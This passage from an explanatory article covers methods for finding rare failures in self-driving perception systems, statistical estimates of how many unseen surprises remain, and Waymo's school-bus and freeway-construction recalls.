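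The person beside the pole is the most useful find. The model detects them in the original, so ordinary testing would count the image as a success, but a slightly dirty lens could make the car miss them. Missing the distant person will usually be harmless, because the car will have many more chances to detect them as it gets closer. The road worker is the most dangerous case, but it goes unnoticed because the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

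This method mainly finds inputs close to the point where the model changes its answer. The definition by Ouyang and colleagues is similar but requires a true label. The method can miss confident errors, which usually stay confident after a slight change. Testing one kind of change at a time also misses weaknesses that only combined changes reveal, as in Wan and Wang's experiment. If the blur is too strong, it removes the evidence itself, and a person only six pixels tall may vanish for people too.

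Errors caused by such changes may also help predict other errors. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang trained one model to predict when another would be wrong. The first model learned best from the second's mistakes on slightly altered adversarial images, and could then predict mistakes on other kinds of images. Unlike the simple comparison, this method requires true labels for training. A predictor trained with the wrong labels would treat the missed road workers as correct answers.

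A language model can also estimate how likely it is to succeed at a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models, before they tried each of 1,140 programming tasks, how likely they were to solve it. Most were better than chance at separating the tasks they could solve from those they could not. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. They could identify the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest had little relation to their success.

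The economics experiment also added misleading details to the problems. These lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and by 21 points on problems that the models usually solved without them. The drop was largest on problems the models had rated as easy, so a team that reviewed only the questions its model rated as hard would miss much of it.

### Seeing what the model sees

People might predict failures better if they could see how the model arrives at its answers, but the evidence is mixed. Folke and colleagues found that people caught more of an AI's errors when they saw example pictures or maps of the image regions that influenced its answer. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), people guessed which wrong label a network had given a picture. They were right 73% of the time without a visual explanation and 63% of the time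 with one. The two studies used different tasks, and an explanation may make people suspicious of an answer without helping them guess what it was.

Explanations can also affect people's judgement. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, asked people to predict whether a classifier would label pictures correctly. One group began without help and then saw where each picture lay among others in the classifier's feature space. The group's accuracy at recognising what was in the pictures fell from 98.9% to 92.4% in the next block of trials and was 93.4% in the one after. A control group stayed at about 98%. People who learn to judge pictures by a model's features may become worse at noticing its errors.

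One way around this is to give the two views to different people. For *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) built a driving simulator with two seats, each with its own steering wheel and pedals. A network labelled every pixel of the simulated view as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The first driver saw only this coloured map of labels, along with the speed and the state of the traffic lights. The second saw the normal view and, like a driving instructor, could brake or steer whenever the first was about to do something dangerous.

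If the network labelled a pedestrian as road, the first driver would see an empty street and keep driving, while the second would see the pedestrian and intervene. The simulator saved the three seconds before each intervention. To collect scenes quickly, Kowol and colleagues used a network they had stopped training early, and the second driver had to intervene every 3.34 kilometres on average.

They chose 50 interventions that involved pedestrians, which gave them 1,500 images at ten per second. They swapped these for 1,500 of the 5,100 original training images, so that the amount of data stayed the same. Because the new scenes contained more pedestrians, they also made a control set with about as many pedestrian pixels but no scenes from interventions. They then trained networks fully on each set and tested them on ordinary scenes and on 21 further dangerous ones. The table gives the same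 overlap score as in the fog experiment, where 100 is perfect:

| Training images | Pedestrians, dangerous scenes | Pedestrians, ordinary scenes | All categories, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0 | 49.4 | 69.5 |
| More pedestrians | 54.0 | 55.9 | 69.1 |
| Scenes from interventions | 56.8 | 53.8 | 71.7 |

The collected scenes raised the pedestrian score in dangerous situations by 10.8 points, but simply adding pedestrians raised it by 8.0, so only about a quarter of the gain came from choosing scenes by intervention. In ordinary scenes, the network trained on extra pedestrians did better. The paper's text reports a gain of 2.19 points for pedestrians and no benefit from simply adding more of them, but those statements match the average over all categories, not the pedestrian scores.

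Kowol and colleagues then had the same two people drive with each of the three fully trained networks, without knowing which was which. With the original network, the second driver intervened 13 times in 411 minutes, or about once every 32 minutes. With the network trained on intervention scenes, the second driver intervened 11 times in 528 minutes, or once every 48 minutes. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the two networks were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large in favour of the new one about one time in five. With the network trained on extra pedestrians, the driver intervened 21 times in 500 minutes, more often than with the original, although this network had scored better on pedestrians in both tests.

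A major strength of the method is that neither driver has to find the scene odd. A pedestrian crossing an ordinary street counts if the network's view leads the first driver towards them. The method would even catch the mislabelled road workers if the simulation contained any. But the drives took place in good weather, and the method misses errors that the first driver can work around. For example, the drivers learned to ignore patches that the network briefly mislabelled as cars or people, but a real car's software might brake for them.

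### Sorting 1,000 clips

Whichever methods a company uses, it ends up with a pile of recordings that somebody has to sort. Suppose software has flagged 1,000 short clips. A reviewer records whether each clip looks odd to her and whether the system made a mistake. The figures below are invented, but they follow the proportions that Sharifi Noorian and colleagues found with DenseNet121:

| | System made a mistake | System was right |
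|---|---|---|
| **Looks odd** | 110 | 80 |
| **Looks ordinary** | 290 | 520 |

The 110 mistakes that involve something odd are what most people mean by edge cases. Engineers should rank them by how much harm they could do, then check whether the odd thing caused the mistake. If a car fails to stop for a person in a bear costume at dusk, the dusk might be the cause. Engineers can test this by simulating the same scene with ordinary clothes, and collect more examples with costumes only if the costume matters.

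The 80 odd clips that the system handled correctly require no fixes, but some are worth keeping as tests for the next version of the software. The reasons for its correct answers are also worth checking. In an example from Sharifi Noorian and colleagues, people found a picture of a small helicopter against smoke atypical for the category "firefighter". The network classified it correctly because it had learned to associate smoke with that category, so it might give the same answer for a bonfire.

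The 290 ordinary-looking mistakes need the most investigation because their clips show no obvious cause. The engineers should first check the labels of similar training images. They can then group the clips by the model's features and look for what each group has in common. If the model labelled several birds near red objects as firefighters, they can recolour the objects and see whether the label changes. If they find no visible explanation for a group, they can still label more examples like it and test whether training on them helps.

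Most of the 520 ordinary clips that the system handled correctly are false alarms, and engineers can use them to adjust the flagging software. Some may be near misses. If the system failed to detect a person in a slightly blurred copy of a clip, that clip belongs with the mistakes, even though the system was right about the original.

A company that kept only the clips that looked odd to its reviewer would keep 110 of the 400 mistakes and throw away 290. She would be filtering by how she describes the scenes, but the search was meant to find weaknesses in how the model describes them. Training on the remaining clips might make the system better with bears and costumes, but it would do little for people beside light poles, so the next batch would contain the same ordinary-looking mistakes.

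It is reasonable to look at odd clips first. In this example, 58% of them contain a mistake, compared with 36% of the ordinary ones, so a team with time for only 100 clips would find more mistakes that way. Odd clips may also include more situations that nobody has planned for. But this doesn't justify deleting the ordinary clips, which still contain most of the mistakes, and a common mistake could cause more accidents than a rare one.

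The reviewer should record what is in the clip before she sees the system's output, since people's labels can drift towards the model's output. She should leave judging whether the clip looks odd until last, so that she doesn't skip the check for mistakes because the clip looks ordinary. Somebody should also label a random sample of the clips that the software didn't flag. None of the detectors described here is likely to flag the mislabelled road workers, so a random sample may be the only way a reviewer sees them.

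The table compares the methods by the kinds of scenario they tend to find. Scenarios that are new only to people usually don't require fixing the system, so a "yes" in that column mostly means extra work. The last column covers familiar scenarios that the system still gets wrong.

| Method | New to both | New only to the model | New only to people | New to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people to predict errors | Often | Seldom | Yes, as false alarms | Seldom |
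| Expert hazard analysis | Yes, if someone thinks of them | Sometimes, if the experts know the sensors and the data | Yes | Sometimes, if a test follows |
| Paying people to find confident errors | Yes | Yes, if a searcher tries them | No, because a right answer earns nothing | Yes |
| Distance from the training data | Yes | Yes, including harmless changes | No | No |
| Disagreement between models | Often | Often, unless the models share the weakness | Seldom | Seldom, if the models share the wrong labels |
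| Comparison with a degraded copy | If the answer is unstable | If the answer is unstable | Seldom | Seldom, because confident errors are stable |
| Two drivers, one with the network's view | Yes, if dangerous and in the simulation | Yes, if dangerous and in the simulation | No | Yes, if dangerous and in the simulation |
| Labelling a random sample | Seldom, because they are rare | In proportion to how common they are | Seldom, because they are rare | In proportion to how common they are |

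## How many surprises remain, and whether new data removes them

A company that has found and fixed 1,000 failures may be nearly finished or hardly started, depending on how many kinds of surprise there are. A surprise is an event in which the system doesn't behave as its developers expected.

### Two worlds with the same rate of surprises

Koopman compared two imaginary worlds in his 2018 slides. In both, a car has an unsafe surprise once per million miles. Its developers test it for a billion miles, so they see about 1,000 surprises, and they fix each one.

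Suppose there are 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles on average. In a billion-mile test, each kind appears about ten times. The chance of missing any particular kind is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so the developers almost certainly see all 100. If their fixes work, no unsafe surprises remain.

Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. About 1% of them, or 995 kinds, appear in the test. Fixing these leaves 99,005, and the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million, even though the developers have made ten times as many repairs as in the other world.

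More driving reduces surprises only slowly. Koopman estimates that a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Driving 10 billion miles would reveal 9.5% of the 100,000 kinds of surprise, and fixing all the kinds found would raise the distance between surprises to 1.1 million miles.

The world with 100,000 kinds has a heavy tail, meaning it has so many kinds of rare event that together they occur often. Koopman compares training on such a world to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets. The sample probably won't include a million-dollar prize, even though people buy tickets for the biggest prizes. Likewise, severe crashes are very rare per mile but matter more than anything else in the data.

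The figures for both worlds are invented, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the heading of his slide about the real world. Real roads presumably have some common kinds of surprise and many rare ones. Developers need a way to measure how much of the tail they have not yet seen.

### Counting the surprises seen once

The number of surprises can't show developers which world they are in, because it is about 1,000 in both. The number of repeats can. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

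chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

Here N is the number of surprises in the log, and N₁ is the number whose kind appears exactly once.

To see why this works, suppose you remove one surprise from the log at random. The chance that the rest of the log contains no other of its kind is N₁/N, because N₁ of the N surprises are the only ones of their kind. The next surprise on the road has almost the same chance of being a new kind, as long as the mix of surprises isn't changing.

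| Log | Surprises | Kinds seen exactly once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| World with 100 kinds | 1,000 | 0.05 on average | Nearly 0% |
| World with 100,000 kinds | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |
| Invented log from a small fleet | 60 | 45 | 75% |

In the small fleet's log, the other 15 surprises might be five kinds that appeared three times each. If this fleet has a surprise every million miles, perfect fixes for all 50 kinds would raise the distance between surprises to only about 1.33 million miles, because three quarters of future surprises will be of other kinds. With so few entries, the true share of surprises that are of other kinds could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The estimate also doesn't give the number of missing kinds, which could be 200 or 200,000.

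The estimate fails if developers fix each kind of surprise as soon as it appears. No kind can then appear twice, so the estimate is 100% even in the world with 100 kinds. To avoid this, the team can run the old software on new recordings and log the surprises that would have occurred without the fixes.

The estimate also depends on how someone decides which surprises are of the same kind. Suppose the log includes a person in a yellow raincoat, a road worker in a yellow jacket and a child in a yellow costume. One engineer might count these as three kinds and another as one, "people in yellow". If the second engineer merges 30 of the 45 single surprises into larger groups, 15 single surprises remain and the estimate falls from 75% to 25%. An engineer who treats every difference in light and position as a new kind will have 60 kinds and an estimate of 100%.

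It seems best to count two surprises as the same kind if one fix removes both. Engineers can test this by fixing one and replaying the other on the new software. If software fixed to detect a worker still misses a child, the engineers should log the two misses as different kinds.

### When discoveries slow down

The rate of new discoveries can fall sharply while most kinds of surprise remain unfound, though many teams would take the fall as a sign that they had found nearly everything. Suppose a car can meet 100 common kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 10 million miles, and 100,000 rare kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Its developers first discover about 11 new kinds per million miles. After 100 million miles, they have seen each common kind about ten times, and discoveries have fallen by 91%, to one per million miles. About 99,900 rare kinds remain, and the discovery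 rate will hardly fall further over the next billion miles.

*Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* recommends tracking how often new edge cases turn up. If none appears in a million miles, more driving may no longer be worth the cost, but the list may still be incomplete. One such stretch is weak evidence anyway, because even when new kinds turn up once per million miles on average, 37% of million-mile stretches contain none.

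An incomplete list of corner cases may be good enough for a system that only assists a driver, since helping in nine emergencies out of ten is better than not helping at all. It may not be good enough for a driverless car, because nobody is there to handle the tenth emergency.

### What a simulator can't supply

Simulated driving costs much less money than real driving, but it tests a car only on events that somebody put into the simulator. A billion real miles would also expose the car to odd events that nobody had thought to include. Driving round the same simulated block a billion times would show very little, and a simulator without kangaroos would never have revealed Volvo's problem with them.

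In the world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a simulator that contained every surprise from the first billion miles would include only about 1% of those in the second billion.

Simulators are still useful for known situations. Engineers can repeat a rare event thousands of times, vary the light and the speed, and check that a fix works. Koopman, Kane and Black add that simulation lets ordinary cars with human drivers collect much of the data, but it doesn't reduce the number of miles needed to find rare events. They also warn against rerunning the same simulation until the car passes. The car is then free of the bugs those tests can find, but it may still fail in a slightly different situation.

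### Surprises that arrive together

Claims about safety per mile usually assume that mishaps are independent. Koopman's rule of thumb is to test for 3 to 10 times the average distance between mishaps that the developers want to demonstrate. The factor of 3 matches a standard calculation. If a car averages one critical mishap per 100 million miles, and mishaps are independent, it has a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of driving 300 million miles without one. A car that does so therefore probably averages fewer than one per 100 million miles.

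Now suppose the average is the same but mishaps come 50 at a time, because a storm or a power cut affects many cars at once. Such an event then happens once per 5 billion miles on average, so a fleet that is no safer than before has an e^(−0.06), or 94%, chance of avoiding one for 300 million miles and passing the test.

Many kinds of surprise could arrive together. Koopman, Kane and Black mention wildfires, clock changes, coordinated attacks on a security flaw, and the unusual-looking pedestrians of Halloween and Mardi Gras. This has happened with power cuts. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out.

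Identical software makes this worse because every car has the same defects. A company can fix each problem before it does much harm only if few cars encounter it in the meantime.

### Waymo and school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a good test of whether collecting examples fixes an edge case. School buses are common in the United States, and they flash red lights and swing out stop signs while children get on and off. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped until the signals are off. Many Austin buses have cameras that record cars that break this rule.

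NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo explained the cause in a December filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August 2025 then changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

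According to Waymo, the cause was a conflict between two sensible aims, triggered by a change elsewhere in the software, rather than a shortage of pictures of school buses. The fix gave priority to staying stopped. Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September and finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles eight weeks later, on 17 November. It linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

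The defect may not account for every passing. Austin's school district counted 19 in a letter that the regulator followed up on 24 November (Austin ISD, 2025). Some may not have led to a citation, or may have had other causes. Atlanta's schools counted nine from May 2025 onwards (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Any from that spring came before the software release that Waymo blamed.

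The district complained that five of its 19 cases came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, so some of those cars may have had the old software, but that can't explain the cases after that date. By mid-January the total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

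In December the district had tried to help by providing a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars, and the tests lasted four hours. A spokesperson quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* described the work as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo cars passed two or three more buses afterwards. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report whose headline says the attempt didn't work.

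Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, but it isn't clear that the data failed, because Waymo has not disclosed whether it trained on the recordings or when any retrained software reached its cars. Pictures of flashing lights also probably wouldn't fix the conflict described in the recall filing, because a car that stops for a bus and then moves out of the bus's way has already recognised it.

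At least one passing had yet another cause, a remote assistant's mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives more detail on this January case. The weather was clear, and the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. Its software seems to have been uncertain whether the bus's signals were active, since it queried the assistant, who gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. More training might have made the query unnecessary.

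A parent therefore sees passing a school bus as one kind of surprise, while an engineer sees at least two or three, each needing a different fix: a conflict between aims, a human error and perhaps difficulty reading the lights.

Another possible explanation for why the training didn't work, which Koopman calls speculation, is end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions without separate parts for recognising objects and planning. This may produce sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but once such a network has learned something bad, it can be hard to work out which new examples would correct it. The recall filing describes predictions and priorities but doesn't disclose which parts of the software were learned, so it doesn't show whether he is right.

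Waymo's chief safety officer says in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week and do better than human drivers. The first claim can be true even with two dozen improper passings in Austin, but checking the second requires comparing Waymo's rate of passings per encounter with that of human drivers, and the published counts don't provide that comparison.

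In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had been adequate, because most of the recorded incidents had happened after it. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Both claims can be true. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and the inquiry. If the cars had kept receiving citations at a rate of one every two weeks, the chance of none in that time would be about 1 in 22,000. So if Waymo's figure is right and its cars still met as many school buses, some fix probably worked, though the company hasn't said whether it was new data, new rules or better remote help.

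Surprises at roadworks are also hard to count. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes a recall Waymo issued in June 2026. In November Waymo issued another because its cars could enter closed freeway lanes, and California barred them from freeways after several had driven into active construction zones. If both recalls involve the same defect, the June fix was inadequate, but if the defects differ, the fix may have worked and Waymo then found another kind of surprise.

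### Whether a model has to meet every combination

The heavy-tail argument holds only if each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Many developers would object that a good model learns something more general. A person who has learned to avoid a sofa in the road doesn't need a separate lesson for a wardrobe, and a capable model may not either.

This could make a very large difference. Take the world with 100,000 rare kinds and suppose that they come in families, so that fixing one member fixes the whole family. After a billion miles of testing, the results would be:

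| Kinds in each family | Number of families | Share of surprises removed | Miles between surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | Nearly all | Usually no surprises left |

With families of 1,000, the heavy tail disappears, and the car is in Koopman's scenario with 100 kinds of surprise. The dispute is therefore about how far a fix generalises.

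A model can also generalise without a fix, by handling a new combination correctly the first time, so that the combination never becomes a surprise. If a better model halved the number of rare kinds of surprise from 100,000 to 50,000, the car would start with 2 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million, but the remaining kinds would be just as hard to find.

Waymo cites its safety record as evidence. Its spokesperson claimed that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than a human benchmark. The company also cites a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, in which a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that its model predicts an attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. She had minor injuries, and the regulator is investigating whether the car was driving appropriately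 for a school zone.

A fleet with a good record must be handling many scenes that its training data didn't contain, since no two streets are alike. But most miles are routine, so the average is weak evidence of how the fleet handles rare combinations. Developers also prepare for a child stepping out from behind a parked car, and the cars have human help.

Another Waymo recall involved two common things, a police officer and a blocked view, in a combination the software couldn't handle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that a robotaxi followed an officer's directions at a junction, then something briefly hid the officer from view, and there was a collision.

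The independent 2026 experiments with altered pictures and text, described earlier, partly support both sides. In Arif and colleagues' tests, accuracy under one or two changes predicted average accuracy under more changes fairly well. Wan and Wang's models passed nearly all the joint tests, but the few failures were spread over many questions, which is a heavy tail on a small scale.

These experiments used small models and artificial changes, so they don't show how a current driving system would respond to a new street scene. The evidence makes it unlikely that a model must encounter every combination, but it doesn't show that a developer can safely leave some untested. Koopman expects artificial training data from generative AI to help with some combinations but not to be enough. He thinks catching enough edge cases for acceptable safety is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

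### Noticing a surprise and asking for help

If the list of surprises can't be completed, a car has to cope with some that nobody has found. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argued that cars need a way to detect surprises as they happen, so that they can stay safe while uncertain.

Noticing surprises and responding safely can achieve more than fixing known problems. Suppose a car notices 90% of its surprises in time, and slowing down or asking a person leads to a safe outcome in 95% of those cases. Then 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5% of surprises remain dangerous, so the average distance between dangerous surprises rises from 1 million miles to 6.9 million. In the example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and fixing raised that distance to only 1.01 million miles.

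Both percentages are invented and would be hard to achieve, because learned systems can be overconfident and novelty checks miss many failures. Koopman adds that the remote assistant must understand the scene, which may require reviewing what happened before the call, and must have enough time and control to resolve the situation. The assistant can also be wrong, as in Austin, and the car cannot correct the answer.

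There may also be too few human assistants when many cars meet a surprise at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. On average, only three or four assistants are busy, so a staff of ten is usually enough. If a power cut makes all 1,000 cars ask at once, the ten assistants need 200 minutes to answer them, and the last cars wait in the road for more than three hours.
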